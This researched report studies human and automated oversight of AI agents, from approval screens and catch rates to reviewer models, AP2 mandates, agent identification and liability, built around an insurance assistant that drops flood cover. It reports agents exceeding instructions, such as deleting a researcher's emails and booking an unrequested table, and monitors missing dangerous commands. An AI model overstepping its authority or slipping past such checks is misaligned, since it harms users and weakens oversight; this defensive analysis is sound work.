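Much of the data on real use comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until August 2026 asked most users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all of them. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests they engage more when the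 question is about what they want. They may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well people detect danger.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 to around 9 percent of turns. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking every action and instead stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Many interruptions are therefore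 meant to steer the work more than to prevent harm.

Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Of those 105, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that showed a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A program that treats repeated approval as standing permission could therefore act against its user's wishes.

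### How often people catch a bad action

In four experiments, researchers planted bad actions and counted how many the participants stopped. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge agents' requests, with a different approval screen for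 each group of 20.

| Experiment | What people had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among ordinary requests | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden faults in finished code | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain request | Actions that broke the user's instructions | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Actions nobody had asked for | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, screen showing consequences | Actions that broke the user's instructions | 76% |

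The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the rates are highest where bad actions were common. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment broke the user's instructions, so their volunteers had good reason to stay suspicious. Real agents go wrong less often, which makes the 13.6 percent more worrying. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. However, they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the automatic alternative.

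People often don't know they have missed something. When Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to fix a hidden fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79 percent of the time. A visible failure seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, although these numbers are small. In Yan's experiment, one of the unrequested actions was buying a $12 travel insurance policy. Twelve of the 34 people who had to approve every action bought it. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

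A fuller account of the agent's work doesn't necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to use an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. In a follow-up study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

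*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that agents avoided more of the tricks on manipulative websites, such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden fees, when a person supervised them. But the supervisors' attention narrowed to what the agent was doing, and the work was mentally tiring.

### Automation bias and Green's objection

Psychologists saw these problems in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", in which automating routine work leaves a person to supervise but takes away the practice they need to step in. Later researchers distinguished complacency (monitoring a reliable system less closely) from automation bias (deferring to its recommendation without checking other evidence). In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who monitored simulated flight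 instruments with a mostly reliable automated aid missed more events than people without one. An approval request encourages both complacency and automation bias, because the system is usually right and has already chosen an answer.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues from this kind of evidence that oversight policies can make flawed algorithms look acceptable. The 41 policies Green surveyed assume, without evidence, that people can oversee government algorithms well. A government agency can then answer complaints about a flawed algorithm by adding a human reviewer, and put the algorithm into use even though the reviewer can't correct its flaws. Green would instead require the agency to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both claims to public review. Hindi (2025), in *Can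 having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green's later remark that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

A weak reviewer is better than none only if the reviewer's presence doesn't lead people to use the system much more. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of harmful actions lets 70 percent through. If the operator feels reassured and runs more than about 1.43 times (1/0.7) as many actions, the total harm is greater than with no reviewer.

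A better reply is that oversight can improve. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study caught far more with a good screen than with a plain one, and supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study did help. Green could accept this, since the proposal asks for such evidence. Consumer software also differs from government because customers can use approval to express a preference as well as to catch an error. Only the customer can decide whether flood cover is worth another £9. Green's objection does apply to an operator that adds a "Pay?" button, never tests whether customers notice a missing flood clause, and advertises that the customer is always in control.

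### What 250 approvals a week let through

Suppose that a user's agents ask for approval 250 times a week, one action in 200 is harmful, and the user catches 30 percent of the harmful ones. The expected number that get through each week is

250 × (1/200) × (1 − 0.30) = 0.875

or about 45 a year. The table shows what happens to this invented user after various changes.

| Change | Harmful actions per week |
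|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Software approves a random half of the requests | 1.06 |
| User sees only the 50 riskiest requests, which include all the harmful ones, and still catches 30% | 0.88 |
| User catches 60% | 0.50 |
| Limits in code block 80% of harmful actions before the user sees them | 0.18 |
| Limits in code block 80% and the user catches 60% of the rest | 0.10 |

Asking users for approval less often does not help by itself, but it gives them time to examine each request properly. It makes matters worse if some harmful actions no longer reach them. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with a plain request and 33 seconds when the screen showed the action's consequences. At those speeds, 250 plain requests a week take 68 minutes, while 50 requests that show consequences take 28 minutes.

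Limits in code help most in this example, but only because of the assumption that they block 80 percent of harmful actions. They help more than doubling the user's detection rate as long as they block more than 43 percent. That depends on whether a programmer can write the harm down as a rule. A £400 cap, for instance, would not have stopped the purchase of a £362 policy without flood cover.

### Limits that don't depend on attention

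A coded limit sits outside the model. For example, the operator can give the agent a payment card that declines anything over £400, or permission to read email but not to send it. An instruction in a prompt is not a limit of this kind. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes an investor who asked an assistant to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which cost the investor a $200 cancellation fee. An assistant without permission to book could not have made that mistake.

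*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out a common order for such rules. The program first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a safe list, and asks a person about the rest. It sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Sorting errors are the main risk. Yan tested a model that assigned software tools to everyday categories such as "spend money". When a rule banned a category, the model let through 14 percent of the tools in that category and blocked 4 percent of the tools outside it. Users learn little about any particular run from coded limits, but they can rely on something definite, such as "it can't spend more than £400".

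Users don't necessarily set firm limits when they can. Yan let one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked 40 percent of unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent in the group that reviewed every action individually. Yan added people to the rule-setting group after random assignment ended, so the gap is somewhat less certain than it looks.

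Delays and reversible actions give the user a second chance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins wherever possible. Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8 percent of the actions its models took through its public programming interface were irreversible. A model made that estimate, however, and a reversible action can still do harm. The insurance assistant could buy the new policy three weeks before the old one ends. UK customers can usually cancel a new home policy within 14 days, so the customer could back out while the old flood cover was still in force. This only helps if the customer finds out about the change in time. Vogel cites a public record of 59 agent incidents, which took a median of 70 days to come to light.

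### Asking at fewer, better moments

Most agents that ask for confirmation do so either constantly or only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for points in between. They calculated where a check would save the most time, given how long people take to confirm a step, find an error and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, checks at these points cut the time to finish a task by 13.5 percent compared with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The experiment did not measure how many harmful actions people caught. For the insurance customer, a natural checkpoint would be the table of six quotes, before the assistant chooses. The customer would learn what the market offers and could change course without any work having to be redone.

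It is hard to guess from a system's accuracy how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

### A second model as reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model does most of the approving in place of the user. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each action that the fixed rules don't settle, then reasons at more length about the ones it flags. It would have blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined,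 the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The model did worse when requests were ambiguous, missing 81 percent of the risky actions in an outside test of 128 such scenarios summarised in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that relying on a model is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison wants more independent confirmation and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes.

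A person and a model don't make independent mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six (5 percent) of the 116 dangerous commands that the model missed, well below their usual rate. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 percent with the model alone to 89.6 percent. Yan's experiment showed a different weakness, in the users' own review. In one group, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but the users approved 46 percent of them.

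The design of Claude Code's reviewer would need to change for insurance. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's actions, but withholds the agent's explanations and the documents the agent has read so that they can't influence its decision. An insurance reviewer with the same inputs would approve a £362 purchase under a £400 limit, because the exclusion is in a document it never receives. Automatic review also means that users know less about the agent's work, since they hear mainly about the actions the reviewer blocks.

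### A better question than "Pay £362?"

The prompt "Pay £362? Yes/No" has the customer check the price, the one thing the operator's code has already checked. The amount is below the limit and below last year's premium, so most customers would press "yes". The screen doesn't mention floods or show whether pressing "no" will start a new search or let the old policy lapse.

Hossain and colleagues propose that approval screens should repeat the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its combined consequence, and link every claim to evidence. The table below shows how these four principles might apply to the renewal, with a final row for the choices.

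| Part of the screen | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Renew home insurance, keep flood cover, pay at most £400" |
| Action | Buy policy 4 for £362, starting when the old policy ends |
| Consequence | Your old policy covers flood damage. This one does not. |
| Evidence | The exclusion clause, with a link to the insurer's full document |
| Choices | Buy a policy with flood cover for £371; buy this one without it; buy nothing, and the old policy ends on 31 March |

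The consequence line has to come from a reliable source. Hossain and colleagues' software builds it from a record of what the agent did rather than from the agent's own account, and reports "unknown" when the record is incomplete. If the operator's code had cut the exclusion, a screen based on the shortened document would omit it too. The screen must therefore use the insurer's full document and warn the customer if it can't establish whether the policy covers floods. If the model had misjudged the exclusion, the customer could catch the mistake without knowing its cause. If the system prompt favoured a partner, the customer would see the £371 alternative but would still need a separate line disclosing the operator's commission.

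Even with such a screen, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 24 percent of the requests that broke the user's instructions. They also refused 14 percent of legitimate requests, compared with 8 percent with the plain screen. When a simple log showed the same facts in time order, volunteers approved 32.5 percent of the bad requests, a difference from the new screen that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving people the relevant facts at all.

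The operator therefore shouldn't rely on the screen to protect the flood cover. If a coded rule required flood cover, the assistant would need to ask the customer only when no policy with it was within the £400 limit: "The cheapest policy with flood cover costs £415. Do you want to pay more, or give up flood cover?" Only the customer can answer that, and someone who gets one such question a year is much more likely to read it than someone who gets 250 requests a week.

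## How can others check whom the software acts for?

The insurer that sells the new policy sees even less of the decision than the customer does. It receives a request for a quote, then an acceptance and a payment. The sender could be a person with a browser, an assistant acting on a customer's instructions, or a fraudster with a stolen card. Even if the insurer recognised a genuine assistant, it wouldn't know that the customer had asked to keep flood cover.

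Blocking every agent would turn away many real customers. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports figures for the third quarter of 2026 from Arkose Labs, a bot-protection company. Arkose classified 77.4 percent of AI agent sessions as legitimate, but 97.7 percent of those carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. At these rates, an insurer that blocked all of 1,000 agent visits would turn away 774 legitimate ones. If it admitted only agents with a verified disclosure, it would still turn away 756. Arkose classified the sessions itself and has a commercial interest in the results. Still, the low rate of disclosure fits the AI Agent Index, which, for most products, found no documented practice of telling third parties about the AI.

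### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examine three kinds of measure that could tell others more about an agent.

An agent identifier shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and sometimes which one. In a request from one program to another, it could be a single line of text. A general label would let the insurer apply its rules for agents. A unique identifier could also link the purchase to a particular assistant, its operator and its user. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" with details such as test results, the agent's goal and the companies responsible for it. A regulator that received complaints about a scam could then find the operator and ask it to investigate or shut down the agent.

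Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap, because the monitoring software has to decide immediately. An operator could pause a large payment until the user confirms it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Monitoring can also reveal patterns across many agents that wouldn't be visible in a single action. For example, ten thousand assistants switching customers to the same insurer within an hour might overload the insurer's systems. The operator doesn't have to store what it monitors, which matters to customers who want their data kept private.

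Activity logs, like the operator's trace, help people investigate afterwards. The counterparty would also keep a log, but the insurer's log would record only what the assistant requested and bought.

### Who would hold the information

Most of these measures are fairly easy to apply when an operator runs the agent, because the agent's inputs and outputs already pass through the operator's systems. They are harder to apply when users download a model and run an agent themselves. Chan and colleagues identify two other places to apply them. Cloud companies could look for very large deployments on their machines and ask the customer for proof of identifiers or logs. Counterparties could refuse agents that don't identify themselves. A cloud company wouldn't notice an insurance assistant running on somebody's laptop, but the insurer would, unless the assistant imitated a person clicking through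 the website.

Each option gives somebody more power over users. Information about an agent that handles a person's shopping, banking and letters is nearly the same as information about the person, and governments or operators could use it for surveillance. A handful of cloud companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If shops and banks accepted only agents from certified operators, users would have to choose among those operators, even if all of them kept excessive logs.

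Chan and colleagues therefore recommend more research before anyone adopts the measures, and discuss ways to reduce the risks. Investigators could get statistics by default and identifiable records only when they show a compelling need. A non-profit could certify agents for free, as Let's Encrypt does for websites, so that people who run their own agents aren't excluded. Authorities could also require identification only for high-risk services. For a home insurance purchase, an identifier that names the operator and confirms that the assistant is acting for a real customer seems sufficient, so the insurer doesn't need the assistant's full log.

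### A signed mandate for the renewal

A mandate records what the customer authorised the software to do and within what limits, which the insurer can't learn from an identifier. A digital signature lets others check this record. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has changed the text since.

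Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, in September 2025. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two linked mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant, which here is the insurer. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet that supplies the card details, and to the company that processes the payment. Each mandate can start as an "open" set of limits, which the agent later ties to one "closed" purchase. If the customer is absent when the assistant buys, the renewal would work like this:

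1. The assistant repeats the task back to the customer and drafts the limits: which insurers it may use, which policies it may buy, a maximum of £400 and an expiry date.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, without an AI model, displays the limits. The customer approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint scan, and the software behind the screen signs the two open mandates. They contain the assistant's public key, so no other agent can use them.
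3. The customer leaves. The assistant collects quotes and chooses policy 4, and the insurer sends it a signed offer at £362.
4. The assistant writes a closed version of each mandate for this offer and signs both with its own key. Each includes a hash of the offer, so neither will work for a different policy.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandates, including the £400 limit, and releases a payment token for this purchase.
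6. The insurer checks that the checkout mandates match its offer and the customer's limits. The payment processor checks the payment mandates and takes the money.
7. The insurer and the processor return signed receipts, each with a hash of the mandate it refers to.

All the checks have to run in ordinary code. AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker because they assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in the text of a web page hijack an agent.

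The design also limits what each company learns. The assistant can show an insurer that the insurer is on the approved list without revealing which others are. The £400 limit is in the payment mandate, and an insurer that uses a separate payment processor doesn't need to see that limit. This reduces the risk that an insurer will read the customer's limit and raise its quote.

In a dispute, an investigator can combine the mandates and receipts to see what the customer's limits were, what the insurer offered and what the assistant accepted. The specification doesn't cover how long anyone must keep these records or how a customer can get them.

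### Why the faulty purchase still verifies

A purchase x passes if the signatures and hashes are valid and x satisfies every limit in the mandate:

verified(x) = S(x) ∧ L₁(x) ∧ L₂(x) ∧ … ∧ Lₙ(x)

S(x) is true when the signatures and hashes are valid, each L is one limit, and ∧ means "and". A condition that isn't among the limits can't change the result. The standard limits for checkout mandates cover only the merchant and the items, while those for payment mandates cover things like the amount, the payee and the date.

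| Condition | Limit in AP2 | Who checks it | The £362 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at most £400 | Amount range | Credential provider | Passes |
| Buy from one of six insurers | Allowed merchants | Insurer | Passes |
| Buy a home insurance policy | List of acceptable items | Insurer | Passes if policy 4 is on the list |
| Keep flood cover | No standard limit | Nobody | Not checked |

The list of acceptable items could protect the customer if it contained only policies with flood cover, but the assistant drafts that list. If the operator's code had cut the exclusion from policy 4, or the model had misjudged it, policy 4 could be on the list when the customer signed. An insurer can require the customer to come back and confirm if it isn't sure its policy meets their needs, but it has little reason to doubt a valid mandate for its own product.

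AP2 lets others define new limits, so the insurance industry could add one for flood cover. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires software to treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. If an insurer hadn't adopted the flood limit, the purchase would therefore fail or the customer would have to approve it directly. If the insurer's signed offer stated that the policy excluded floods, the new limit would stop the purchase whatever the cause. The insurer would be checking its own sale, but if it let a bad one through, its signed offer would be evidence against it.

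According to the documentation, enforcing the limits keeps the worst financial and logical effects "strictly bounded" even when a model chooses badly. The limits do cap the payment at £400, but they don't cap the loss if the house floods, which could be tens of thousands of pounds.

A valid signature is good evidence of authority, because it shows that whoever controls the signing key approved these limits for this assistant. It doesn't show that the assistant chose well or that the customer understood the limits. The operator could even use it against a customer who complains. If the assistant left flood cover out of its draft and the customer approved the draft without noticing, the operator could produce a valid mandate for the policy the customer didn't want. The mandates also contain nothing about the system prompt or the rejected quotes, so they wouldn't show why the assistant chose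 badly.

### Whose signature is it?

Under AP2, either the customer or the assistant's operator can sign the open mandates with their own key. In the first arrangement, an outside issuer that the insurer trusts gives the customer a digital credential that works with many assistants. In the second, the operator signs after the customer has approved the limits on the operator's screen.

Signing with the operator's key is simpler, because the customer doesn't need a credential in advance. But the insurer has to decide which operators to trust, and the signature proves only that the operator vouches for the customer's consent. AP2 requires the operator to keep the key out of the AI agent's reach, which protects against a hijacked agent but not a dishonest operator. If the customer and the operator later disagree about whether the request included flood cover, a mandate signed by the operator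 is weak evidence for the operator's side.

AP2 had more than 60 partners at launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. PayPal argued that without a common standard, companies would face more fraud and uncertainty about who was accountable. Version 0.2 is available, and the standard is still being developed at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Industry support is broad, but the partner list doesn't show how many shops or insurers accept mandates, or how many purchases use them.

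AP2 also leaves other protocols to establish which agents a merchant should trust. Web Bot Auth covers part of this by having automated software sign its web requests, so that a site can check which operator sent them. The signature doesn't show what the customer authorised, so an insurer might reasonably want a mandate as well.

### Must an agent identify itself?

A shop that can recognise agents can also block them, which is central to Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a short text that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

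Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity also argued that its agent acts no differently from a person visiting the store in a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

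On 9 March 2026, a district judge sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon's site, but the order was soon paused during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw it out on 4 August. The hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the court decided that this was the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the ACLU had urged the court to reject that reading. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view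 that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

The ruling is narrow. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. It didn't decide whether agents should have to identify themselves. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

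*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the case is back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, complaining that it didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords. Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon's notice to Muse users cites conditions "to which our customers have agreed", so a customer who sends an agent may be the one breaking the contract.

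Amazon has the better argument on identification, because a seller needs to know that it is dealing with an agent to ask for a mandate or investigate a bad purchase. But Perplexity's case against blocking is stronger, at least where a dominant shop may want to keep out a rival's shopping tool. A law could require agents to identify themselves and also limit the grounds on which large shops may refuse them. Without that limit, an agent that identifies itself risks losing access even if it has a valid mandate.

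The appeals court's reasoning might not protect an assistant like the one in the insurance example. If the operator's own servers contact the insurers' computers, the operator looks much more like the one accessing them. Ropes & Gray warn that this kind of design may produce a different result. A US operator of such an assistant would be safer getting each insurer's permission first.

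## Who answers for a harmful decision?

Suppose the insurance customer's house floods eleven months after the renewal, and the repairs cost £30,000. The insurer refuses to pay because the £362 policy excludes floods. The operator says the model chose the policy. The model developer has no contract with the customer, and its contract with the operator probably disclaims errors in the model's output. Each company can argue that someone else should bear the loss, and in the meantime the customer pays for the repairs.

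### Many hands

People usually blame someone who both caused a harm and was at fault. When a large group builds a system, there may be no single person who meets both conditions. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands", a phrase from earlier work on government officials. Her main case was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also left out the hardware safety locks of an earlier model and at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

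Many people contributed to the bad renewal too, and most of them could defend what they did. A programmer shortened the policy documents to save money, and a tester checked only that the assistant stayed under the price limit. A manager agreed a commission with the partner insurer. The model developer trained a model that may give exclusions too little weight, and the insurers described their cover in prose.

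Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it and know enough to predict it. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that blaming either of them would then be unjust, and that nobody is responsible, because the machine can't be blamed either.

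Critics deny that a system's unpredictable behaviour means no one is responsible for it. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap would result from human choices about design, use and who must answer, not from the technology. Daniel Tigard pointed out in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms, so someone may owe an explanation or a repair even when blame would be unfair. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci took a middle position in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which treats gaps in blame, moral explanation, public accountability and the duty to prevent harm as separate problems with separate remedies.

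The critics seem mostly right about the renewal. Nobody needs a new theory to blame a manager who secretly favoured a partner, or a team that cut text from insurance policies without testing the result. Matthias's argument is stronger if the model misjudged an exclusion that was in its prompt. But someone can still answer for the operator's decision to let the model buy policies with no check on flood cover, when the operator knew it couldn't predict every choice the model would make. A person or company can also owe compensation without being guilty, as employers often do for their employees' mistakes.

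### Blaming the nearest person

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even if they had little control over what happened.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and its failure to guard against complacency in its drivers.

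Consumer software puts its users in a similar role. If the insurance customer had pressed "yes" on a screen that read "Pay £362?", the operator could present the purchase as the customer's own decision. Yet people often approve bad actions when the screen leaves out the relevant fact. AIhub has published a related criticism that the word "autonomous" can deflect responsibility from companies while leaving the workers around a system exposed to liability.

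### The contract with the insurer

The customer might first try to undo the purchase. The cancellation period ended long before the flood, but a court can sometimes refuse to enforce a contract if one side was seriously mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. When programs make the deal, the court has to decide whose knowledge counts.

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used its own program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. When the program lacked enough market data, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut off the exchange's outside price data, and most orders disappeared. Quoine's software then automatically closed other customers' positions by trading with B2C2 at the fallback price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2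 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers on the other side would never have knowingly accepted such a price. The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic and did only what their programmers had told them, so it looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or intended from the time of writing the program until the trades took place. The programmer had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 and had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades stood. Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

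The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model, since nobody who wrote the insurance assistant's prompt decided to buy policy 4. But the customer would probably lose under either approach, because the insurer sold a standard policy at its normal price and nothing in the transaction indicated that the customer wanted flood cover.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the software's actions count as those of the person who uses it. Under an optional rule, the other side can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Here, the customer couldn't reasonably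 have expected the software's action, but the insurer neither knew nor should have known that. This could change if the insurer learned of the flood requirement from the mandate.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, published non-binding model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. The rules generally attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer, but they also impose duties on the company that supplies it, such as giving the consumer control over the assistant and disclosing conflicts of interest. In *Agentic AI and consumer protection*, the Brussels think tank CERRE still asks EU lawmakers to clarify whether contracts made through AI agents are valid and how consumer law applies to them.

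### The contract with the operator

The customer has a better claim against the operator. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that supplies a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and its terms can't remove that duty. A court would try to put the customer in the position that a competent renewal would have produced. Suppose the £371 policy would have paid for the flood, minus a £500 excess. The claim would then be

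£30,000 − £500 − £9 = £29,491

where £9 is the extra premium the customer would have paid. To prove this, the customer needs the £371 quote, which the app never displayed. An operator of a free app might also argue that the customer paid nothing and so had no contract for a service, even though the purchase earned it a commission.

If an assistant drops flood cover from a customer's policy and the house never floods, the customer loses almost no money. The assistant could therefore drop flood cover from thousands of policies, and the operator might face claims from only the few customers whose houses flooded.

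### Why the assistant isn't a legal agent

If a human broker had bought the wrong policy, the customer could turn to agency law, which governs agents, people who act on behalf of a "principal" and under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* why AI software doesn't fit this legal meaning of "agent", even though it is called one.

A legal agent has to agree to act for the principal, and software can't agree to anything. Agency law also depends on penalties. A human agent who exceeds the principal's instructions may lose pay, become personally liable for the deal, or owe punitive damages for disloyalty. These penalties can't deter a program, which has no money to lose and can't fear a lawsuit.

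Desai and Riedl also see a danger in courts stretching the law to treat software as a separate legal person. Companies could then use the software to limit their own liability, as owners do with a corporation. The company would keep the profits, while people harmed by the software would have a claim against software that has no assets.

They recommend using agency law as a specification for what developers should build. Under agency law, an agent's authority includes what the principal said and what a reasonable agent would understand from it. In their example, an assistant must get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning and picks a courier that charges $150 when others charge $100 or $75. The boss stressed the urgency and named no price limit, so the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive courier.

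The insurance instruction left much less room for judgment because the customer had asked to keep the flood cover. A human agent who bought the £362 policy would have exceeded their authority and might have had to pay for the loss. The insurer could still have held the customer to the contract if it reasonably believed that the agent had authority. Agency law protects outsiders because people would be reluctant to deal with agents if principals could disown any bargain that turned out badly.

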